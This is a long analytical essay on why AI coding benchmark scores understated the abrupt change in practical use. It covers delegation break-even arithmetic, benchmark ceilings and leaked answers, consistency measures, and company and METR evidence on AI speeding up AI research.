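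Standards also differ between projects and reviewers. The gap in the maintainer study was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of that difference may come from the individual reviewers. Both METR studies also used mature projects with strict rules. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not care about its documentation, so the test score could be nearly right for them. No single correction, such as halving every score, would work for all users.

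OpenAI notes that tests written for one particular change may also reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been a small problem in the maintainer study. The maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a valid change for only one of those issues.

A maintainer's acceptance is also an imperfect measure of finished work. *Merged, Not Measured* reports tests of 30 merged performance fixes. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, while nine had no significant effect or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown the maintainer whether the fix worked.

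## Why a score can rise smoothly while use changes abruptly

The leading coding models of November 2025 were less than five points apart on SWE-bench Verified. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* lists 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic put Opus 4.5 at its highest effort setting 4.3 points ahead of Sonnet 4.5. Yet its testers reported that tasks "near-impossible" for Sonnet a few weeks earlier were now within reach. Many programmers date a change in their work to the same weeks. Willison asked what single-digit margins meant for the problems he had to solve every day.

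The scores and the testimony could both be right. Willison suggested this with his "invisible capability line", and four premises support it. People delegate a task only when it is worthwhile, so a small gain in capability can change what they do. Small gains per step compound over a long task. Tests have ceilings and faults that hide part of a gain. An average score also doesn't show whether a model succeeds every time.

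### Delegation has a break-even point

Suppose a repair takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Describing it to an agent takes 10 minutes and checking the result takes 26. If the result is bad, the programmer throws it away and does the repair by hand. Delegation then saves time on average only if the agent's success rate p satisfies

p > (d + c) / T

where d is the time to describe the task, c the time to check the result and T the time to do the work by hand. Here the break-even point is 36/60, or 60%. An agent that improves from 57% to 63% crosses it, and a programmer who never delegated such repairs now has a reason to delegate all of them.

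Faster checking can make delegation worthwhile, just as a better model can. If good automated tests cut the checking time to 13 minutes, the break-even success rate falls to 38%. If describing the task and checking the result take longer than doing the job, delegation saves no time at any success rate.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) compares what an organisation would spend on buying software with what it would spend on having agents build it. The cost of building includes writing, checking, hosting and maintaining the software, moving to it, and the expected cost of failure. Building pays when this total, adjusted for factors such as convenience and trust, is lower than the cost of buying. Better agents may reduce the cost of writing, but the paper leaves open how they affect the costs of checking, maintenance and failure.

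A lower price alone can also take a user past the break-even point. On Aider, a coding benchmark, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. A chart of the best scores would not show this drop in price.

A coding assistant can also become worse to use without a change in the model. Kan, Nanos and Kruse's *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (2026) describes three bugs that affected Claude Code in March and April 2026, two of them for weeks. Several engineers at their firm, SemiAnalysis, noticed the decline before Anthropic explained it. A benchmark that ran the same model in a different harness would probably not have shown the decline.

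One objection is that an agent just past the break-even point saves too little time to explain the large change that programmers describe. At 63%, the agent in the example saves less than two minutes per repair. A possible reply is that success rises as checking time falls, because programmers learn which jobs an agent handles well and inspect those less closely. If success rises to 75% and checking falls to 15 minutes, delegation saves 20 minutes per repair. But this requires success to rise by 18 points, not three or four, and less checking lets more bad work through.

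People and tasks also have different break-even points, so total use could rise gradually even if each person switches suddenly. The purchasing data that Malo and colleagues collected fit this objection. In a 2026 McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. Yet in-house software's share of US software investment fell from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025. That series values in-house software by developers' pay, so it would miss any extra software produced by the same staff.

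Programmers might switch at more similar times than firms do, since they use the same few agents and get each new release at once. If so, trends in their activity should change at about the same date. Malo and colleagues looked for such a change on four public registries where programmers publish reusable code. Growth in new packages rose on all four after February 2025, but the records don't show one shared date for the change. The best-fitting date was August 2024 for one registry, May 2025 for another and August 2025 for the other two. They tested only the months from August 2024 to August 2025, so for three of the registries the best-fitting date is at the edge of the range and the true date may lie outside it.

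### Small gains compound over long tasks

Errors compound more over 100 steps than in the earlier 20-step example. On the same assumptions, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of the tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 90%. On a test of single steps, this improvement would be a gain of 0.9 percentage points.

According to Peng and colleagues, an agent's chance of completing a task falls to a chosen rate s after roughly log(s) / log(p) steps, where p is now the success rate per step. At 99% per step, an agent has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lets an agent take on tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

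Real agents read error messages and try again, so their errors are neither final nor independent. Peng and colleagues use the simple formula only as a baseline. But even with recovery, the completion rate can be just as sensitive to small improvements. An agent that is right 99% of the time and repairs half of its mistakes behaves like one that is right 99.5% of the time, and completes 61% of 100-step tasks. If it learns to repair nine mistakes out of ten, it completes 90%, even though its first attempts are no better.

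Errors can also make later errors more likely. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues that varied the share of mistakes in a model's earlier outputs while keeping the format and the point of measurement fixed. The model was more accurate when its earlier outputs contained fewer mistakes. An agent that avoids one mistake may therefore avoid later ones too.

Compounding explains the scores of November 2025 less well. A SWE-bench Verified task already takes an agent many steps, so the score reflects any compounding within the task. Compounding can explain a larger change in daily use only if daily work is longer than the benchmark's tasks. If a job has four parts, each as hard as one of those tasks, raising the success rate per part from 76% to 81% raises the rate for the whole job from 33% to 43%. For a job with ten parts, the rate rises from 6% to 12%, so in both cases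 the agent still fails more often than it succeeds.

### What long tasks reveal beyond matched short ones

Long tasks might differ from short ones in some way that multiplication misses. To make the comparison that Peng and colleagues propose in *Benchmarking the Residual*, researchers first divide a long task into stages, each with its own pass condition. They run the agent on each stage from a correct starting point, with the same model, tools and harness throughout, and multiply the success rates:

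P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Then they let the agent attempt the whole task from start to finish and compare the results:

horizon residual = ln(P(expected) / P(observed))

For example, an agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. A residual near zero means ordinary compounding accounts for the result. A negative residual means the agent did better than its results on the individual repairs predict, perhaps because it recovered from mistakes that the separate tests counted as failures.

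A positive residual doesn't identify the cause. The agent's earlier edits may have damaged the code, the long record may have distracted the model, or the agent may have lost track of the goal. Peng and colleagues suggest changing one thing at a time, such as clearing the context at intervals, to see whether the gap shrinks. A single pass-or-fail result cannot distinguish these causes. In a survey of research on long tasks, Chen and colleagues found that such results become less informative as tasks lengthen.

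Some existing benchmarks allow a rough comparison. SWE-Milestone has 98 development stages from seven software projects. Peng and colleagues report that agents score about 80% or more when they start each stage from correct code, but at most 38% when they must continue from their own work. One agent's score on the scikit-learn project fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. ChainSWE's linked bugs, described in the previous section, show a smaller drop of the same kind.

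Nobody has combined the separate scores according to which stages depend on which, so these drops are not residuals, and ordinary compounding could explain part of them. The method also has a practical difficulty. If the correct starting point for stage three comes from a human solution, it may not fit the design the agent chose in stage two. The separate rates may then describe stages that could never form one run.

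Even so, the comparison points to a gap in SWE-bench Verified, where every task starts from code that people wrote. An agent could get better at building on its own earlier work without scoring higher on that benchmark. The figures compare test conditions, not successive models, so they can't show whether agents improved in this way in late 2025.

### Ceilings, faulty tasks and leaked answers

A test also stops showing improvement when the best models approach its highest attainable score. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) illustrates this saturation with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Since 2024 all leading models have scored between 88% and 93%, a range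 so narrow that the differences between them could be due to chance.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark. It reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

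The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, a tool that draws diagrams of programs had to start reading a certain kind of label in the code. The tests loaded a function called get_annotation, but that name wasn't in the task description, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one original repair fixed three problems with a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

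About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only three points above Opus 4.5's score. Better models can also lose points for good answers. Anthropic describes a customer-service test in which the airline didn't allow changes to a basic economy ticket. Opus 4.5 found that the rules let the customer upgrade the cabin first and then change the flights. The test counted this as a failure because its designers hadn't anticipated the solution.

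Leaked answers raise scores instead. SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects whose code and release notes are likely to be in models' training data. OpenAI first suspected a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a new option, edit_only, that wasn't clearly specified in the task description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added this option around version 4.1.

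OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. For some tasks, all three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change, the file it was in and the programmer's comment. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and on 23 February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting them. The questioning proves that the models knew some answers, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

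But higher scores on the benchmark were still possible. Kan and colleagues point out that Claude Mythos gained more than ten points on it after others had called it saturated, and they think the gain is meaningful. A gain that large from about 81% would exceed the 84% ceiling, so Mythos must have passed some of the faulty tasks. It may have inferred what the tests required from each project's conventions, or it may have remembered the answers. Either way, a much better model in November 2025 could have led by more than three points, so the ceiling explains only part of the small margins.

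OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning found fewer and milder leaks in that test, and no model reproduced a complete repair. Two months later, according to Kan and colleagues, OpenAI featured a different coding test in its announcement of GPT-5.5 and put the SWE-bench Pro result at the bottom, where it was lower than that of Claude Opus 4.7. Because companies choose which scores to feature, their announcements are a selective record of progress.

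### Averages hide consistency

A model that scores 90% might succeed every time on nine tasks out of ten, or nine times out of ten on every task. In the first case, a user could trust the model with those nine tasks, but in the second they would have to check everything it produced. Coding scores are often ambiguous in this way. On Vibe Code Bench, where agents build web applications from short descriptions, Malo and colleagues list recent models with scores of 86–92%. These scores are averages from tests of each application's functions, so they don't show how many applications work completely.

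Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Within each family, the names, order or layout vary while the underlying problem stays the same. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and calculated

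pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where c of the n answers are correct. This is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all correct, while pass@k is the chance that at least one is. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs, its average is 83% and its pass@4 is 100%, but its pass^4 is only 33%. The product of the four pass^4 values in a family gives the chance that 16 runs, four on each question, all succeed.

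The top five models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on this stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 on the stricter measure. When Astra used more reasoning, its single-try score rose from 94.9% to 97.8%, while its chance of getting all 16 runs right rose from 74.3% to 92.4%. For a user who needed every answer to be right, failures would fall from about one family in four to one in thirteen.

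Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that any test requiring 16 successes will magnify small differences. But someone who leaves a model to work without checks also needs it to succeed repeatedly. The requirement is less severe than it sounds, because failures cluster on particular questions. If Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of success on every run, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because its errors fall on a few questions, which a user could learn to avoid. Across the 18 models tested, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from questions that it sometimes answered correctly.

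Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their test models had failed, so the 85.8% figure is not a success rate for ordinary requests. Images appear in 58% of the questions, mistakes in reading them caused 73% of the wrong answers, and the models had no tools, so the results may not apply to coding. The results also don't show that models are less consistent than people, because people answered each question only once. On the 136 questions they tried, one from each family, people were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores.

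Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues, which found that consistency had improved more slowly than average accuracy on several agent benchmarks. This evidence doesn't favour the explanation that agents suddenly became reliable in late 2025 while their average scores barely moved, though even a slow improvement could take some users past their break-even points.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

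Researchers had already debated the reverse problem, in which scores jumped but the models' abilities may not have. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, scores stayed near zero until GPT-3 models reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then rose sharply.

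Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules caused most of the sudden jumps reported in language models' performance. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% and then to 90%. If errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 17% and then to 59%. The average number of correct digits rises steadily from 2.5 to 3.5 and then to 4.5.

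When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, progress looked smooth. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for close answers. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual gains look sudden.

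Later work partly supported both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain value. This happened even with scoring that gave partial credit, so the scoring rule can't explain every threshold. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that several supposed jumps followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from weaker models, so progress can be steep and still predictable.

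Strict scoring often suits users, because a sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong. An ability may therefore improve gradually while its usefulness rises abruptly. SWE-bench Verified also gives no partial credit on a task, but its score is an average over 500 tasks of different difficulty. Models learn to solve them at different times, so the average can rise smoothly while each task goes from unsolved to solved. A programmer whose work resembles a small group of those tasks may find that models suddenly become much more useful.

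### Measures that did register a change

Some measures did capture the improvement. Anthropic gives applicants for one of its engineering jobs a difficult two-hour exam, and it reported that Opus 4.5 scored higher than any human candidate had. This was the company's own test, but it shows that a hard enough task could separate the new model from strong programmers while SWE-bench Verified showed a lead of a few points.

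METR's time horizons also grew faster than an informed forecaster expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, while the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. Within weeks, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Measured in doublings from Opus 4.5's five hours, Opus 4.6 had covered more than half of the growth she expected for the year.

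The estimate for Opus 4.6 was too imprecise to establish a jump on its own. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, which he recalled as about 14.5 hours, to eight or 20 hours.

Malo and colleagues tested whether the trend itself had changed. They fitted a trend to METR's data for leading models released in 2023 and 2024, before the preview of Claude Code in February 2025, which they call the coding-agent break. They then extended that trend and compared it with later models. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, and the median was 3.6 times the prediction, or nearly two extra doublings.

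This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence that it did so suddenly. Malo and colleagues took the date of the break from a product release instead of looking for the date that best fits the horizon data. Growth that sped up gradually, or at some other time, would also have put the later models above the line. Malo and colleagues warn that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result.

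Their break also comes nine months before the turning point that programmers describe, and METR's figures show no jump at that later date. The horizon rose by 50% in the three and a half months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, less than the nearly 80% that METR's trend since 2023 would have predicted. The estimates are uncertain enough to hide a moderate jump, but they fit better with fast, fairly steady growth that reached many programmers' break-even points around the same time.

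One weakness of the threshold argument is that almost any abrupt change in use can be attributed afterwards to a hidden threshold. A fair test would fix the threshold in advance. Malo and colleagues outline such a test for software purchases but have not yet carried it out. Researchers would choose a job and a standard for accepting the work before the agent starts, then record the model charges, human time, checking and later maintenance, and repeat this as models improve. If the argument is right, costs and success rates should change gradually, while people should start to delegate close to the point where delegation becomes worthwhile, judging by the recorded costs.

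## Evidence from working software and research teams

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools on programmers' ordinary work. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

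The developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed they had saved 20%. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it had taken about 80.

The trial assigned tasks at random, so developers couldn't keep the easy ones for AI. Random assignment isolates the effect of the tools better than the later records from AI companies do. But the trial covers only a small group of developers who already knew their code well, using models that are now nearly two years old. This kind of trial can show whether people finish tasks faster with AI, but not how much of a task an agent could have finished alone.

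### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, reports that data from a follow-up study suggest more recent models do speed developers up materially. METR also concluded that its method had become unreliable.

Some developers declined to take part, and others kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on five of them and not affect the rest. If she withholds the first five, the trial finds no benefit, although AI would save her two and a half hours. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggest.

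Many developers had also started to run several agents at once. If each agent takes an hour, a programmer running three may finish three tasks in that hour. A study that compares time per task would record three one-hour tasks and miss most of the gain.

The refusals fit the previous section's break-even argument, since people who clearly benefit from delegating to an agent have a reason not to work without one, but they don't show how much time those people save. METR has explored other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. These transcripts don't include a matching task that the same person did without an agent.

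### Agent-workdays and dollars

The most detailed records since then come from OpenAI, which published data on its own research organisation in September and November 2026. Its September figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures usage. Until June, the agents' total running time was still below the people's total working time.

By November the average at OpenAI was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Its usage data cover most but not all of the tools they use.

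The 3.1 figure is based on running time, which doesn't measure how much of the agents' work is good. Fortune (2026) presented it as a striking detail of how AI was speeding up OpenAI's research.

Spending has a similar weakness. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of model input and output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. In October the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000. EconoTimes reports several possible causes of the increase besides greater activity, including a shift to more expensive models and changes to the harness. The amounts are based on list prices, so they don't show what the computing cost OpenAI.

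The number of agents running at once is more informative about how people work. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four. A person can't approve every edit in four sessions at once, so this suggests a move away from close supervision. However, OpenAI's September count included subagents, so a researcher who gave one agent one job could reach four if that agent started three more.

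Running several agents is less common elsewhere. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied users of OpenAI's Codex in *The Shift to Agentic AI* and found that a little over 10% ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development.

Johnston and colleagues also counted the text that OpenAI's employees generated with Codex and ChatGPT. The median researcher generated more than 50 times as much in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much. These usage records show very large changes in adoption and working habits, but they do not measure how much more work employees completed.

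### How OpenAI judged task length and success

OpenAI's success rates come closer to measuring end-to-end completion. For the September report, the company used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines and sorts records of work. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and counted only those whose real outcome it could establish. Its graph omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

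The advantage of this method is that it uses real tasks. Researchers wanted the results and had not chosen the tasks to suit an automatic test. OpenAI's figures for how long the tasks take people are weaker evidence than METR's, because OpenAI relies on estimates, while METR pays people to do many of its tasks. Because the method needs tasks with a clear outcome, it also favours work such as repairing a program over choosing a research direction. OpenAI describes success rates as complex to develop and validate.

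The November report used an updated method, so its figures don't continue the September series. It shows that the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention doubled between March and October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

METR's formula roughly converts these rates into time horizons. The calculation below places each group of tasks at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

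| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon, calculated from these rates | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon, calculated from these rates | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6 times in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely changed because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. Two points give weak support for a curve, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the example shows that the same records can indicate rapid or very slow progress, depending on the success rate chosen.

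### When people change what they delegate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. A benchmark avoids this problem because every model gets the same tasks.

A change in the mix of tasks could have produced a rise like the one OpenAI found. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. If a company used agents with these success rates only for those two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even though the agents had not improved at either.

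Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable increases in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, which suggests that the mix of tasks may have changed. OpenAI measured this use in tokens, so the number of tasks may have changed differently. Grouping tasks by length doesn't account for a change in the mix, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall into the same group.

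The mix of tasks could also have shifted toward harder ones. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating more high-level work and longer tasks. If people respond to better agents by giving them harder problems, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents improve, and could even fall. The published figures don't show which effect was larger, so the rise from 23% to 46% is good evidence that delegation worked better in October than in March, but weaker evidence of how much the agents improved.

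Counting interventions separates tasks that agents completed alone from those they completed with help, which an ordinary success rate does not do. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had at least one intervention, so the overall success rate in that group was more than twice the rate without help. The overall rate is more relevant to users who want to know whether agents are useful, while the rate without help is closer to end-to-end completion.

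Even the lower figure may understate what agents can do alone. A researcher may step in to save time or because she has changed her mind about the goal. OpenAI's records can show that she intervened, but not whether the agent would have finished without her.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads". That share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the human time it involves and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

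Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% are not comparable, because the first is a share of all the work and the second is a share of the tasks that people chose to delegate. If researchers delegated half of their work and agents finished half of that, a measure like OpenAI's would give 50% and one like Anthropic's about 25%. Anthropic's standard is also looser in one respect, because a task can count as led by Claude even if a person helps to finish it.

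### Code, experiments and opinions

Output is easy to record but hard to turn into a measure of progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimated the effect on a researcher's total output and found that it more than doubled in every economic model he tried.

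Kwa's estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Earlier sections described agents that wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. If agents used only twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase would shrink to fourfold. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

The number of experiments run is a closer measure of research than lines of code. OpenAI reported in September that the number of experiments per active experimenter was at its highest since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown, so agents may not have caused the increase. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that by November the number per researcher had nearly levelled off, while the use of agents had risen about tenfold since July.

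Agents may have kept helping after the number of experiments levelled off. OpenAI describes computing power as a limit on progress that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. Once researchers are using all the available machines, better agents might help them choose and analyse experiments without increasing the number they run. The levelling-off is still evidence against the claim that ten times the usage produces close to ten times the research.

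OpenAI also has a simpler measure, the number of questions researchers post in an internal technical support channel. Posts have declined, and the company knows of no other human-staffed channel where the questions have gone instead. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This evidence doesn't depend on an AI's judgment of its own work, and it suggests that agents have taken over one specific kind of help, though it is partly anecdotal.

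Surveys give a more general picture but depend on people's ability to judge their own productivity. In OpenAI's November survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. The question covered three months of access, so it measures how much people would miss the agents in the short term. A team might answer the same way if it had reorganised its work around agents and could not quickly change back.

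METR (2026) had criticised this kind of evidence in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. It found problems with the survey's sample size and framing, and said the questions lacked detail. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers. Developers in its 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

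Interviews can at least show where people find agents weak. OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". When asked about a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, for GPT-6.2 Astra. This may be an early sign that agents are helping to decide what to do, which usage and success rates would not reveal.

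### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, into whether AI is speeding up AI development. The METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

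METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is an index. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own version. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose in the two periods:

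acceleration = points per year since October 2025 / points per year before October 2025

Anthropic's estimated rate of progress was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

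An index like this can detect a change in the overall pace of progress, but it can't identify the cause. More computing power, new ideas and more staff could all make scores rise faster. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

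Readers can't fully check this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to say which ones depended on redacted material. METR also acknowledges that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

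Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In a document published in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

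The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from the METR report that it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. The index has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't establish on its own whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

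### Other explanations for the faster progress

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread, offers the rival explanation that Anthropic may simply have benefited from reinforcement learning on reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models didn't show a similar change until late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration to the first, the leading models might now be improving four times as fast as they originally did. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once.

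This is a strong objection to treating the index as proof that AI caused the speed-up. METR partly concedes it, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is also consistent with the objection. But METR says its conclusions depend largely on redacted evidence, which the objection can't address.

The shape of the change is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit well with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this version combines a jump with a smaller acceleration. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it harder to believe that Mythos was a single step and that the underlying rate had not changed. Someone who sees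 only public models could still conclude this, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Grendel1209 draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, and its researchers use agents heavily. If agents had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should have seen a comparable gain, yet the number of experiments it ran levelled off. The argument depends on the two companies using agents in similar ways and having the same bottlenecks. It also compares OpenAI's research activity with Anthropic's results, and a company can get better results from the same number of experiments.

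Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that the company's AI research and development did not accelerate significantly from end to end. It also finds that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. These findings are compatible because speeding up one component doesn't change the overall pace if another is the bottleneck. Like Anthropic's estimate, this is a company's assessment of itself.

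### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the data from OpenAI and Google contradict influential forecasts based on time horizons. He compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside each company with the length estimated from benchmarks for the same models. The benchmark estimate is 33 times the internal figure at OpenAI and 41 times the internal figure at Google.

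With the best model available on 1 September, the predicted horizon is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is close to the 16 minutes in the table above, although the table's figure is based on only two groups of tasks.

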